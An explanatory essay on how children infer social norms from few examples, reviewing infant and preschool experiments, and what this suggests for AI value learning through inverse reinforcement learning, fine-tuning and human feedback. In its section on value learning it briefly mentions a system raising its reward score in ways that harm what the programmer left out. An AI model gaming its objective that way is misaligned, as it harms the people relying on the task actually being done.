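# What children's learning of social norms from few examples implies for AI value learning

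## What a social norm is and what it means to learn one from few examples

Social norms are shared standards for how people in a group ought to act in a given context, such as how close to stand to someone while talking, when to queue, or how to play a game properly. Anthropologists find them in every human society. Children learn many of them before they start school, often from very little evidence, and correct people who act differently. Psychologists have studied how children learn norms at least since Jean Piaget's 1932 work on games of marbles. Computer scientists, who took up the question later, want AI systems to learn human values from examples too. It is unclear whether such systems need starting assumptions like a child's or can learn from a large amount of data instead.

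A three-year-old watches an adult take three things out of a box: a suction head, a little building block and a Styrofoam board that has a gutter along one end. The adult puts the block on the board and pushes it across with the suction head until it falls into the gutter. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011), in *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, staged this scene in daycare centres, and many of the children objected when a puppet tipped the board up instead and let the block slide down. Yet the child could have drawn at least five conclusions from what the adult did:

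- It was an accident. The adult meant to do something else, and nothing follows for anybody.
- The adult likes doing it that way. The child can expect this adult to do it again, but other people may please themselves.
- It is a good way of getting the block into the gutter. Anyone with the same goal has a reason to copy it, until somebody finds an easier way, such as tipping the board.
- This is how people here play the game. Tipping the board is then a mistake even though it works, at least for members of the group who are playing.
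- This is how everyone ought to do it, wherever they come from.

All five readings fit what the child saw, and seeing more of the same helps only a little. If the adult repeats the action ten times, an accident becomes unlikely, but the other four readings remain possible. If ten adults do it, personal taste also becomes less likely, although all ten may simply have found the same handy method. To tell a rule from a handy method, the child would need some sign of how people react when somebody acts differently, and a single smooth demonstration doesn't include one. Even a child who concludes that there is a rule still has to work out what it requires. It might require using the suction head, using any tool, or only not touching the block by hand.

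### What makes something a norm

Schmidt and Rakoczy (2023), in *Children's Acquisition and Application of Norms*, identify four features of a norm. It sets a standard of correctness by which particular acts can be judged right or wrong. It also has normative force, meaning that it gives people a reason to act, which they can go against, unlike a physical push. A norm is general, so the norm of queueing in a grocery shop applies to any customer in any shop. Finally, it holds relative to a context. For example, hitting a sparring partner in a boxing ring is fine, but hitting a colleague in the office is not. Generality and context relativity are compatible because a norm can apply to everyone who joins a practice without applying to anyone outside it.

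A child who reads the adult's action as a norm therefore thinks that there is a right way to move the block and that players have a reason to move it that way. The child also thinks that this reason applies to the puppet as much as to the child, and that it stops applying when the game ends.

A descriptive regularity is what people usually do, whether or not anyone thinks they ought to. In English, people also call this "the norm", as in Schmidt and Rakoczy's example of going to the bakery on Saturday mornings. They liken an expectation about a regularity to a weather forecast, which is wrong if the weather turns out differently. The expectation that people should queue still stands when somebody jumps the queue, because it is the queue-jumper who is wrong. In *The Early Ontogeny of Social Norms*, Rakoczy and Schmidt (2013) use the example of clothing to point out that even an arbitrary convention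 shared by a whole community need not be a norm.

In *Normativity*, Schmidt and Rakoczy (2024) also distinguish a norm, a standard that outlasts the situation, from a preference, which is what one person happens to want here and now. An adult who merely likes using the suction head has no grounds to complain when the puppet doesn't use it.

A moral value is a consideration, such as well-being or fairness, that people can appeal to whether or not their group has a rule about it. Moral norms rest on these considerations, and on many philosophical accounts that makes them less arbitrary than the rules of a game, which the players could have set differently. But a group's norms can serve a value badly. Sripada and Stich (2012), in *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms*, cite ethnographies of the Semai of Malaysia, who forbid insults as well as blows, and of the Yanomamö of South America, who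 permit violence to settle conflicts. A good learner of norms would pick up whichever set it grew up with, so an AI system that learned a community's norms perfectly could learn bad ones.

Researchers disagree about how much psychology belongs in the definition of a social norm. Sripada and Stich define a norm as a rule that holds independently of any law or institution, that people are motivated to obey for its own sake, and whose violation typically provokes anger or blame. Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, objects to the word "rule" because the clearest examples of rules are spoken or written sentences, and it is unclear what a rule in the head would be if it is not a sentence. She instead defines normativity by how people behave, which includes complying, enforcing, and commenting on what others do.

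Her definition is practical because an observer can apply it to a toddler or a machine without first knowing how either one stores what it has learned. Compliance alone would be a poor test, though. Schmidt and Rakoczy mention a toddler who moves a pawn one square forward on a checkerboard, which is a legal move even though the toddler is not playing chess. Enforcing a norm or commenting on it is much harder to do by luck, which is why so much of the research on children looks at whether they object.

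### Inductive bias and where it comes from

The child's evidence fits several conclusions, so something besides the evidence must lead the child to favour one. This is called an inductive bias, or prior, and it is whatever makes a learner favour some generalisations over others that fit the same data. Gordon and Desjardins start from much the same definition, which the computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave in 1980. Bias in this sense is not a fault, since a learner without any could store what it had seen but would have no reason to expect anything in particular of a new case.

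*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. Two learners are told that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and are asked for another valid string. One offers "3,4 -> 5", continuing along the number line. The other offers "3,4 -> 3", assuming that valid strings share characters with the original. Neither has misread the example, but they have different biases about which rule it follows. Bayesian models of learning represent such a bias as the probabilities a learner gives to each possible rule before seeing the data, which Bayes' rule then revises.

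Bias can come from built-in structure or motivation. Griffiths and colleagues cite evidence that babies have biases towards tracking objects and inferring causes. A child might likewise be born ready to look for rules, or with a strong wish to do as others do, and the two could look much alike in the child's behaviour. In an artificial neural network, a program that learns by adjusting the strengths of many connections, the counterparts are the architecture (how the connections run), the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts them) and the initialisation (the strengths they start with). Engineers cannot yet specify the bias they want and derive a network that has it. Matching an architecture to a dataset still relies largely on trial and error, according to *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026).

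Earlier learning can also supply this bias. A child who has come across fifty games with rules has good reason to expect the fifty-first to have rules too. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) reports an unusually clear example in a machine. The researchers trained a network only on sequences from made-up "languages", then gave it text in real ones. Its uncertainty about each next byte (in English, roughly each next letter) started at eight bits, which is pure guessing, and fell to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits after a million bytes of text. The researchers chose the made-up languages, so in a sense they still designed the bias, but they introduced it through the training examples rather than through a special architecture for English or any other language.

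A three-year-old has already spent years among people who follow rules and talk about them, so researchers cannot tell from a quick inference at that age whether the bias was there at birth.

Bias can also come from outside the learner, through a teacher's choice of examples. A parent who wants to teach a game will show what matters and leave out what does not. A child who assumes this can conclude more from one demonstration than from seeing the same movements by chance. If the adult could have tipped the board but took the trouble to use a suction head in front of the child, the suction head probably matters. The psychologists Csibra and Gergely have proposed that humans are born ready to learn from such teaching. As Schmidt and colleagues summarise the proposal, a few signals such as eye contact or the child's name lead the child to treat what follows as general knowledge. A teacher's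 help and this inborn readiness could work together, so an experiment has to vary the teaching to separate their effects.

### How AI systems acquire values

In value learning, an AI system learns human values or norms from behaviour, feedback or text instead of being given a hand-written objective. A well-known weakness of hand-written objectives is that a programmer who specifies a reward, meaning a score for the system to maximise, can easily leave out something that matters. The system may then raise its score in ways that harm whatever was left out. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the name "value learning problem" from the AI researcher Nate Soares and divides the problem into identifying which values bear on a decision and estimating how people rank them.

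In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward and searches for actions that earn it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead uses a person's actions to infer the reward they are pursuing. Applied to the adult with the block, IRL might infer a reward for getting the block into the gutter, or one for using the suction head. In its basic form, it would not show what the puppet ought to do, because the inferred reward, like a preference, belongs to one agent.

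Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a network learns to predict the next piece of text from the preceding text. Griffiths and colleagues put this text at trillions of words, compared with an estimated 10 million to 100 million for a human learning language. Fine-tuning trains the network further for a particular use, on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In learning from human feedback, people compare or rate the system's outputs. Typically, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and the system is then trained to produce outputs that the second model scores highly.

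The gap in data explains much of the interest in children. If a child learns from perhaps a ten-thousandth of the text that a network does, the child must bring something to the task that the network lacks, or draw on evidence that text leaves out. But Griffiths and colleagues also argue that a pretrained network can start its next task with quite different biases from an untrained one. Anyone comparing children with networks therefore has to specify whether the network is pretrained.

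None of these methods labels what it learns as a norm. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that the rewards systems learn from human feedback generally have no explicit link to particular values. Someone may prefer one answer because the other broke a rule or because it was dull, and the rating is the same either way. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) similarly argues that a written statement of values has no formal structure that identifies it as a norm, a value or neither, so a model needs some prior commitment about what counts as a norm to tell them apart. This argument is convincing for an isolated sentence but weaker for a model trained on millions of such sentences in use, among complaints, excuses and apologies that indicate which expectations people treat as binding. Experiments are needed to show whether models learn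 this from the context.

### Three questions inside one

Whether AI systems need a child's biases to learn norms is several questions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), a newcomer to a community has to recognise that norms govern some of the behaviour there and then infer what the rules are; people who adopt a norm often become motivated to comply with it and enforce it. Sripada and Stich's model of the mind similarly separates a mechanism that acquires norms from one that stores them and produces the motivation to act on them.

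A person can recognise that a norm exists without knowing what it is. A visitor at a foreign funeral may be sure that there are rules about where to sit but be unable to name one. Young children are strongly inclined to assume a norm exists. *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* describes three-year-olds as "promiscuous normativists" who infer a norm even when the adult has done nothing to indicate one.

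To infer a norm's content and scope, a learner must work out which part of the action matters, whom the norm binds and in which situations it applies. Being ready to see norms everywhere doesn't help a child decide whether the norm covers only suction heads or tools in general, and it adds false rules that the child must later unlearn.

Knowing a norm is different from being motivated to follow it. A swindler may know the norms of honest trade better than his customers do and have no motivation to follow them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes intrinsic motivation, where people comply for the norm's own sake, from instrumental motivation, where they comply to get a benefit or avoid a reprimand and would stop if these disappeared. People who are intrinsically motivated can still break the norm, as when a diner feels motivated to tip but leaves nothing.

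Evidence on one of these questions seldom settles the others. A child who tells the puppet that it doesn't go like that has recognised a norm and formed some view of its content, but objecting takes little effort, and the child might not follow the same norm when doing so means giving something up. A language model that answers questions about etiquette correctly has learned the content, but its answers don't show how it will act when breaking the rule would help it finish a task. The need for built-in bias may also differ from one question to another. Large amounts of text might be enough for learning a norm's content and scope, for instance, but do little to motivate the learner to follow it.

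## Infant experiments on intentions, helping and fairness

Infants who cannot yet talk can't object when a puppet breaks a rule, so researchers have to infer how they understand other people's actions from what they look at and reach for. Six-month-olds have had very little practice with rules, so their expectations of other people are better evidence of the biases a child starts with than a three-year-old's behaviour is.

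### Looking time and manual choice

In a looking-time experiment, an infant watches the same event several times and then sees two new ones, one of which breaks an expectation the researchers suspect infants have. If infants look longer at that event, the researchers conclude that it surprised them. Psychologists call this method violation of expectation. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, describe the scoring in the 76 studies they pooled. A trial ends when the infant looks away for a set time, typically two seconds, and most studies also cap its length, typically at 30 to 120 seconds. The score is the number of seconds the infant looked during the trial. The effect is the score for the first unexpected event minus the score for the first expected one.

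A new event also looks different from the old one, and infants like looking at new things. Careful experiments therefore make the unexpected event look more familiar than the expected one. To test whether infants expect agents to move efficiently, for example, researchers show an agent jumping over a barrier to reach a goal, and then change the barrier. In the expected event, the agent takes a new path that suits the new barrier. In the unexpected event, it repeats the old jump, which now takes more effort than necessary. An infant drawn only to unfamiliar sights should look longer at the new path, so longer looking at the old jump suggests that something other than its appearance held the infant's attention.

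Manual choice is simpler. The infant watches two characters behave differently. An experimenter who doesn't know which character did what then presents both side by side, and the one the infant reaches for counts as the choice. Each infant makes only one choice, so the result is a percentage, which researchers compare with the 50% expected from random reaching. This measure is noisy. If 16 infants reached at random, 11 or more would pick the helpful character about one time in ten.

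When infants are too young to reach for a character, researchers instead time how long the infants look at each one. They treat longer looking as a sign of liking in these studies, but as a sign of surprise in violation-of-expectation studies. Both interpretations may be right for their own kind of study, but any interpretation of looking time requires an assumption about why the infant is looking.

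### Seeing the goal in a movement

In 1998, the psychologist Amanda Woodward published the best-known test of whether infants see a goal in an action. Infants watch a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys, and then the toys change places. The hand next reaches either to the same spot, which now holds the other toy, or to the same toy in its new spot. Woodward's infants looked longer when the hand reached for the other toy, as expected if they had understood the earlier reaches as directed at the toy rather than at one side.

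This early skill may be connected to later moral judgement. *Core Moral Concepts and the Sense of Fairness in Human Infants* (Surian, Parise and Geraci, 2025) cites a study that followed children from seven months to the age of five. Those who had passed Woodward's task as infants did better at five on moral judgements that depend on what somebody intended. However, a generally quick child might do well on both, which could explain the correlation.

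Slightly older children will act on a goal they have never seen anyone reach. In a 1995 experiment, Andrew Meltzoff showed 18-month-olds an adult trying and failing to do something with an object. The children often did what the adult had been trying to do instead of copying the failed movements. *Cultural Learning Redux* (Tomasello, 2016), a review of how children learn from other people, reports the same result with 12-month-olds.

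Huang, Heyes and Charman have suggested that a child might instead complete the action because the toy's shape suggests it, not because of anything the adult intended. Tomasello accepts that this may play a role in some versions of the experiment but points to tasks where it can't. In one, children learned a new verb for an action that the adult tried and failed to do, and they couldn't have worked out the verb's meaning from any property of the object.

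Children of about the same age also distinguish deliberate actions from accidents. When Carpenter, Nagell and Tomasello showed them sequences containing one of each, in varying order, the children copied the deliberate action much more often. So by 18 months a child can rule out at least the first of the five interpretations of what the adult with the suction head did, that it was all a mistake.

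Gergely, Bekkering and Király went further in 2002 and proposed that infants consider why an adult acted in a particular way. Their 14-month-olds watched an adult switch on a light with her head. Infants tended to use their own hands if the adult's hands had been occupied, but were more likely to copy her if her hands had been free. Researchers call this rational imitation, because the infants seem to reason that someone with free hands must have had some reason for using her head. If so, infants can work out from a single demonstration which part of an action matters. The child watching the adult with the suction head would need similar reasoning.

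Other psychologists have explained the result without assuming that infants reason about the adult's reasons. Paulus and colleagues (2011) proposed that infants copy movements that they can match to their own. Infants have to lean on both hands to touch a lamp with their head, and the adult with free hands was resting hers on the table, so infants could reproduce her posture. Beisert and colleagues (2012) attributed the difference to attention, since the odd sight of an adult with her hands wrapped up may distract infants from what she does with her head.

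Tomasello replies that such accounts fit only the original task, and that researchers have since found the same pattern with several others. In his most persuasive example, which involves no copying, an adult makes an ambiguous request for an object when one is right in front of her and another is on a far table. If her hands are free, the child takes her to want the far one, presumably because she could pick up the near one herself. If her hands are occupied, the child doesn't draw that conclusion. This is good evidence that young children consider what a person is able to do, but the posture and distraction accounts of the light experiment remain plausible. Tomasello is also not a neutral reviewer, since he ran several of the follow-up studies himself.

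None of this amounts to learning a norm. An infant who thinks the adult had a good reason to use her head has reached the third of the five readings, that the action is a good way of getting something done, and may go no further. According to Tomasello, chimpanzees raised by humans have given generally positive results in all three kinds of test (failed attempts, accidents and occupied hands), but great apes care far less than children about copying arbitrary gestures and conventions exactly. Understanding goals may be necessary for learning norms from demonstrations, but it can't explain why a child treats an action as the way things are done.

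### Helping and hindering

Infants who can see what somebody is trying to do can also see when someone else gets in the way. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin and colleagues showed 6- and 10-month-old infants a puppet that repeatedly tried and failed to climb a steep hill. One character pushed the climber up and another pushed it back down. Both age groups then tended to reach for the helper. The result suggested that infants judge others by how they treat third parties, well before anyone could have taught them to in words, and it prompted many further experiments.

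Scarf and colleagues objected in 2012 that the climber bounced, and that infants might simply like whichever character they associated with the bouncing. Later studies used scenes without the hill. In one, a puppet drops a ball, and one character returns it while another takes it away. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026), Woo, Tsang and Hamlin recount that five-month-olds reached for the character who had returned the ball and that three-month-olds looked longer at that character. In another, a puppet struggles to open a box, and 75% of nine-month-olds chose the character who helped. In four experiments reported in *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents* (2023), Woo found that children's evaluations of two helpers fitted what they understood about means and ends at their age, which would be surprising if infants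 only liked bouncing.

Other laboratories then tried to repeat the findings. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues attempted the box study twice in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* (2015), and Woo and colleagues now list both attempts among the failures to replicate. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone repeated the hill study in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (2020), using animated videos and detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper. This is weak evidence either way, because even if 64% of infants really preferred helpers, about 7% of samples of 32 would have 16 or fewer infants choosing the helper.

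Lucca, Yuen and colleagues (2025) reported a much larger attempt in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*. It was run through ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that carry out the same experiment to an agreed plan. Thirty-seven laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants between 5.5 and 10.5 months old and included 567 in the analysis. Some infants saw the helper and the hinderer on the hill. Others saw characters push a lifeless object up or down it, to check whether infants simply prefer upward pushes. In the first group, 49.34% chose the helper, and in the second, 55.85% chose the character that pushed upwards. Neither figure differed reliably from chance or from the other. If the true rate of choosing the helper were 64%, a sample of this size would almost never show a rate below half.

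*Correction to "Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers"* (2025), by Lucca and colleagues, corrects a finding that had seemed to lend some support to the 2007 result. The original article reported that infants who had habituated, meaning that they had watched until their interest dropped, were more likely to choose the helper or the upward pusher (53.29%) than infants who had not (49.21%). This suggested that the preference might exist among infants who had watched for long enough. However, the statistic described only the condition with the lifeless object. When Lucca and colleagues tested both conditions together, they found no such effect. The study's conclusions did not change.

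The wider literature is more favorable to Hamlin's findings. *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited*, an updated meta-analysis (a pooling of results from many studies), covers 181 effect sizes from 4,036 children aged up to 32 months. It estimates that 64% of children pick characters who help, comfort or share fairly over those who do the opposite, with a 95% confidence interval from 61% to 68%. This preference is modest, since we would see the same figure if 28% of children always picked the kinder character and the rest chose at random.

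I would not read these two results as a straight contradiction, is how a defender might put it, and there is something to this.

The ManyBabies study tested one puppet show over a narrow range of ages, while the 64% is an average over many kinds of scene and an age range of two and a half years. The hill scenario may be a poor one for detecting the preference. An earlier meta-analysis by Margoni and Surian (2018) found larger effects for giving and taking than for helping and hindering. But the updated analysis found the preference largely stable across types of scenario, so the hill is unlikely to fully explain the difference.

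Sample size probably explains some of the rest. Results from small experiments vary widely, and researchers are more likely to publish the striking ones. Margoni and Surian saw signs of this in the earlier literature, including a suspicious distribution of results among experiments with exactly 16 children. The updated analysis included unpublished work and detected no publication bias, but effects were still smaller in its larger studies, as one would expect if 64% is somewhat too high. Both results are compatible with a weak preference that appears in some scenes but is very small or absent in the hill scene.

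Even where the preference appears, it seems fragile. Woo and colleagues tested 141 infants aged 11 months over video calls, using recordings of the puppet with the ball. Infants looked more at a consistent helper than at a consistent hinderer. When a character acted inconsistently once after four consistent acts, infants showed a preference for the more helpful character in only one of the planned analyses. When the inconsistent act came first, they showed no preference in any of them. Real people are rarely consistent, so an infant whose judgement fails after one exception would learn little from watching them. An infant can also like helpers without believing that anyone ought to help.

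### Equal shares

Fairness looks closer to a norm, because dividing things equally is a standard that somebody can meet or miss. In a 2011 study, Schmidt and Sommerville showed 15-month-olds a person dividing four items between two others. The infants looked longer at a three-to-one split than at an equal one. Sloane and colleagues (2012) found the same with two items and two puppets. Their toddlers did not look longer at unequal amounts when the experimenter merely uncovered items already in place, so the act of distributing seems to matter, not just the unequal result.

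Sloane and colleagues also tested whether toddlers expect rewards to match work. A woman gave two people a task, such as tidying up, and then rewarded them equally although only one had done it. Toddlers generally expected the rewards to reflect effort, but not when the woman could not have known who had worked, a pattern that a simple preference for equal rewards would not produce.

Results from the first year are more mixed. Buyukozer Dawkins, Sloane and Baillargeon (2019), in *Do Infants in the First Year of Life Expect Equal Resource Allocations?*, start from two earlier experiments with conflicting results. Ten-month-olds had looked longer at a two-to-nothing split than at an equal one, while six- and nine-month-olds had looked equally long at three-to-one and two-to-two splits. One explanation is that infants learn about fair division towards the end of the first year by watching the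 people around them. In support of this, 12- to 15-month-olds with older siblings looked longer at unequal splits, but those without siblings did not. The other explanation is that infants expect equal division much earlier but show it only when the display is very simple.

To test the second explanation, Buyukozer Dawkins and colleagues staged a live show with two penguin puppets. The penguins danced, turned to an experimenter who announced that she had cookies, and cheered. She then gave one cookie to each penguin or both to the same one. Nine-month-olds looked longer at the unfair division. When the penguins neither moved nor spoke, the researchers expected infants to look equally long at both divisions, because arranging cookies unequally in front of toys isn't unfair. In a further experiment with four cookies, nine-month-olds looked about equally long at two-two and three-one divisions.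 Four-month-olds, tested with two cookies, also looked longer at the unfair division.

The researchers take this as support for an early expectation of fairness that limits in counting or memory at first hide. But the null result with four cookies could also mean that infants expect everyone to get something and have no view about how much. Such infants would react to a two-nothing split and ignore a three-one split. The researchers also raise the possibility that young infants notice only when one party gets nothing. Testing a seven-one split would help distinguish these explanations, because infants who expect equal shares but have trouble with small differences should react to it, while infants who only expect everyone to get something should not.

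The small samples also call for caution. Each combination of condition and event had ten infants, a number the researchers call "admittedly small" and chose because earlier experiments had found large effects. If the real effect is closer to the average that Kunin and colleagues report for looking-time studies, ten infants per group would usually be too few to detect it, and the positive results would need to be replicated in larger samples before they could support firm conclusions.

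Surian and colleagues reviewed this literature to ask whether infants have anything like a concept of justice. They looked for four features: impartiality, a restriction to what agents do to one another, a sense of obligation, and a link to conflicting claims. They found good support for the first two, consistent but not conclusive evidence for a sense of obligation, and no direct evidence for the link to conflicting claims.

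The evidence on obligation comes mostly from experiments on praise and reward, and it is hard to interpret. In one experiment, 15-month-olds saw a fair and an unfair distributor side by side while a voice praised or scolded. They looked longer at the unfair distributor during praise and showed no preference during scolding. At 13 months, infants looked longer at the unfair distributor during scolding. The reviewers interpret the first pattern as a reaction to a mismatch between the voice and the distributor's behavior, and the second as a reaction to a match. Both interpretations may be true, but counting opposite patterns as support for the same conclusion makes the test weak.

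In another experiment, ten-month-olds watched a bystander reward either a fair or an unfair distributor. They looked longer when the bystander rewarded the unfair one, but only if the bystander had seen the distributions. Surian and colleagues take this to show that infants keep track of what the bystander knows. But Buyukozer Dawkins and colleagues mention follow-ups in which infants also looked longer when a newcomer who had been absent throughout rewarded the unfair distributor. Infants may just expect good things to go to the character they like. Surian and colleagues similarly concede that people can reward or punish out of liking or dislike, without any sense that someone has done wrong.

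Almost all of these infants grew up in rich Western countries. The one exception in the review is Meristo and Zeidler (2022), which compared children aged 12 to 20 months from Sweden and from two Kenyan groups, the Kikuyu and the Samburu. The Swedish children looked longer at unequal divisions, the Kikuyu children looked equally at both, and the Samburu children looked longer at equal ones. This evidence comes from a single study, and nobody has shown that the displays were equally familiar to all three groups. If the differences hold up, either experience teaches infants to expect equal division or it can replace an earlier expectation within about a year. It would also be hard to treat equal division as a fixed starting assumption that all children share.

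### Conformity before speech

Fair division and helping are obviously appealing in themselves, so experiments on them don't show whether infants could learn an arbitrary rule. *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms* (Köster and Hepach, 2024) tested this by showing cartoon characters to 11-month-olds. One character does something pointless, such as knocking two balls together. A second does the same and joins the first, who reacts happily. A third character then either does the same or does something else, such as throwing the balls in the air. The other two either welcome the newcomer or growl and turn away.

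Köster and Hepach measured the infants' looking times and their pupils, which widen in response to surprise. The pupils of about 30 infants widened more when the group rejected a character who had conformed, and when it welcomed one who had not. Neither the angry reaction nor the unusual action had this effect by itself, so the infants were responding to the combination. The researchers had preregistered predictions that both measures would show this difference, but looking times did not.

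Unlike a bare demonstration, these scenes include a reaction to somebody who acts differently, and the infants seem to have had expectations about that reaction. But they may have expected only that characters who act alike get along. Köster and Hepach cite earlier work in which six-month-olds expected a character who had imitated a group to join it. An infant with that expectation would be surprised by the same scenes, but would be thinking about friendship rather than rules.

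The researchers also acknowledge that the result could reflect a descriptive understanding, in which infants know that conformity usually brings approval but have no view about whether anyone ought to conform. They prefer to interpret it as an early, implicit grasp of norms. The control condition, in which objects moved by themselves, showed no effect, but with only one trial of each kind and about 20 infants, it could easily have missed one.

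### Surprise without "ought"

Critics have long suspected that infants' looking times reflect little more than how a display looks. Kunin and colleagues tested this with data from 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. In each study, they compared the effect of an unexpected event with the effect of an event that was only visually new. Infants looked about 2.1 seconds longer at unexpected events than at expected ones, a standardised effect of 0.29. They looked about 1.7 seconds longer at expected but visually new events than at the last familiar one, an effect of 0.24.

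The two effects were similar in size but varied with different factors. The response to visual novelty was larger in studies that repeated the first event until infants lost interest, while the response to unexpectedness was larger in studies with younger infants. Neither factor increased the other response. If unexpected events held infants' attention only by looking different, the same factors should have changed both responses. Some tests suggested publication bias, and correcting for it reduced the effect of unexpectedness to between 0.17 and 0.23, still above zero.

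This is a good defence of the method, although the studies concerned objects and the goals of agents, not fairness or norms. The method's main limit is that looking time alone cannot show whether an infant thinks an action is wrong or only unusual. In one standard test, a ball rolls off a platform and hovers in mid-air. Infants look longer at it because balls usually fall, presumably not because they think the ball has done something wrong. Kunin and colleagues found no evidence that the effect differed between objects and agents, so when an infant looks longer at an experimenter who gives both cookies to one penguin, the infant may only find her behaviour unusual.

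Looking times and pupil size show that an infant's expectation was violated, but not whether the infant disapproves of the person or simply expects something different next time. An infant's choice of which character to reach for gives some information about liking, but an infant can dislike a character without thinking it broke a rule. Attempts to correct the other person would be better evidence. Köster and Hepach cite an early case, in which 18-month-olds tended to correct a partner who switched to doing something different partway through a shared activity.

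## Preschool experiments in which children infer rules and enforce them

At about three, many children begin to object when a puppet handles a toy differently from an adult they have just watched, in words such as "No! It does not go like this!" Psychologists call this normative protest. The child loses nothing if the puppet does things its own way, so an objection suggests that the child is holding the puppet to a standard, which is evidence that infants cannot provide. Schmidt and Rakoczy consider such spontaneous intervention the clearest sign that a child understands that a norm is binding. In their view, an interview can show that a child knows a rule but doesn't directly test whether the child considers it binding.

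### How a protest experiment works

Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, introduced the procedure that most later studies adapt. It begins with a warm-up in which a hand puppet called Max bungles simple tasks, for instance by forgetting a tool he needs. The child gets used to Max making mistakes and learns that it is fine to correct him. Each main task then has three phases:

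1. While Max is away, an adult shows the child two actions with unfamiliar objects. She pushes a block across a board with a wooden bat until it drops into a gutter, and calls this "daxing". She also tips the board so that the block slides down, but treats that as an accidental mistake.
2. The child has a turn with the objects.
3. Max comes back, announces that he is going to dax, and tips the board.

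In the control condition, the adult presents both actions as equally possible and names neither. Max says only that he is going to show the child something, then tips the board as before. A child who just likes the bat should object in both conditions, so the evidence is the difference in objections between the two.

An observer scores the child's reactions from video, and a second observer scores a fifth of the recordings as a check. Only reactions with normative vocabulary, such as "It does not go like this!", count as normative protest. The observers score commands such as "Take the stick!" separately, because a child might give one just out of preference.

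In a study of 24 three-year-olds and 24 two-year-olds, the three-year-olds used normative language more often when tipping the board was a mistake in the game than when it was not. The two-year-olds showed a similar pattern only on a looser count that included commands.

A second experiment, with 24 three-year-olds, tested whether children apply a game's rule only within that game. The adult and the child first used building blocks in the ordinary way. They then played a game in which players rolled a two-coloured block as a die to determine whether they could put a block through a hole in a wall. Afterwards Max built something with the blocks. Children often objected if he had announced that he would join the game, but far less often if he had said he would rather build.

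These children understood that the same act can be a mistake in a game and fine outside it. But the adult had taught them the rules, and in the first experiment she had marked the puppet's action as a mistake in advance. The results show that three-year-olds apply a rule to other people, but not whether they would infer a rule from the action alone.

### Rules that nobody stated

Schmidt and colleagues removed the instructions in their 2011 experiment with the suction head. The adult didn't name the game or use words such as "must" or "right". Sixty-four three-year-olds each watched him perform four actions with four sets of objects, and the researchers varied two things about how he performed them.

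The first factor was whether he taught the children. For half of them, he sat at their table, called them by name and made eye contact three times during the action. For the other half, he was a stranger working at a separate table who looked at nobody. He drew the child's attention only by making a noise with the objects and talking to himself.

The researchers also varied whether he seemed to know what he was doing. In one condition, he took the objects out of his own box as if he recognized them. In the other, he came upon a box he had apparently never seen, muttered "Huh, what's that?" and seemed to improvise. He made the same movements in both conditions.

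Children objected to the puppet in an average of 2.47 of the four tasks when the adult had seemed to recognise the objects, and in 1.13 when he had seemed to improvise. Teaching made no measurable difference. Fourteen of the 16 children who watched the confident stranger objected at least once, compared with 15 of the 16 whom a confident adult taught. These scores count commands, and gestures such as handing the puppet the missing tool, as objections, so children said the puppet was doing the task wrong less often than the averages suggest.

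Children also copied the confident adult more faithfully, so they might have objected only because the puppet did something different from what they had just done. To check this, the researchers compared tasks in which children had copied equally well, and found that children still objected more often after a confident demonstration. When children had copied the whole action, they objected 70% of the time after a confident demonstration and 42% of the time after an improvised one. When they had copied only part of it, the figures were 48% and 16%.

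Children who watched the stranger corrected the puppet as often as children who were taught. This poses a problem for natural pedagogy, Csibra and Gergely's proposal about signals such as eye contact. If children needed those signals to draw a general conclusion, the ones who watched the stranger would have had little reason to correct the puppet. At age three, at least, children can infer a rule without being taught it.

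Teaching could still have a modest effect. With 32 children on each side of the comparison and scores that varied this much, the data are compatible with an effect of up to about two-thirds of a task. The experiment also provides no evidence about infants, who may depend on a teacher's signals more than three-year-olds do. By three, a child has had plenty of time to learn that adults who handle things confidently are usually showing how people use them.

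Teaching may instead affect how firmly a child holds to a rule. In *Young children use pedagogical cues to modulate the strength of normative inferences*, Butler, Schmidt and colleagues (2015) showed 48 three-year-olds similar actions, then brought in five puppets, one after another, that all did things differently from the adult. One puppet could be mistaken, but five in a row suggest that the adult's way was only one of several.

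As in the earlier study, teaching made no difference to how children treated the first puppet. But with the second puppet, children who had received a lesson used normative protest in an average of 0.42 of the two tasks, compared with 0.13 for children who had watched a stranger. There was no such gap in commands and gestures, and from the third puppet onwards the groups no longer differed reliably.

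The researchers had predicted an effect on the second puppet, which makes the finding more credible than if they had searched all five puppets for an effect. Still, the difference is small and both rates are low. The teacher also exclaimed "Great!" when she finished, which was not in the stranger's script, so the children may have responded to her approval rather than to the teaching.

Children's readiness to give up a rule may matter more than the effect of teaching. Butler and colleagues point out that guessing at a rule does a child little harm if the child drops the guess once other people act differently. Insisting on a false rule is more harmful, since other children may rebuke or even exclude the child. A strong bias towards assuming rules would therefore be tolerable in a learner that also gives them up quickly.

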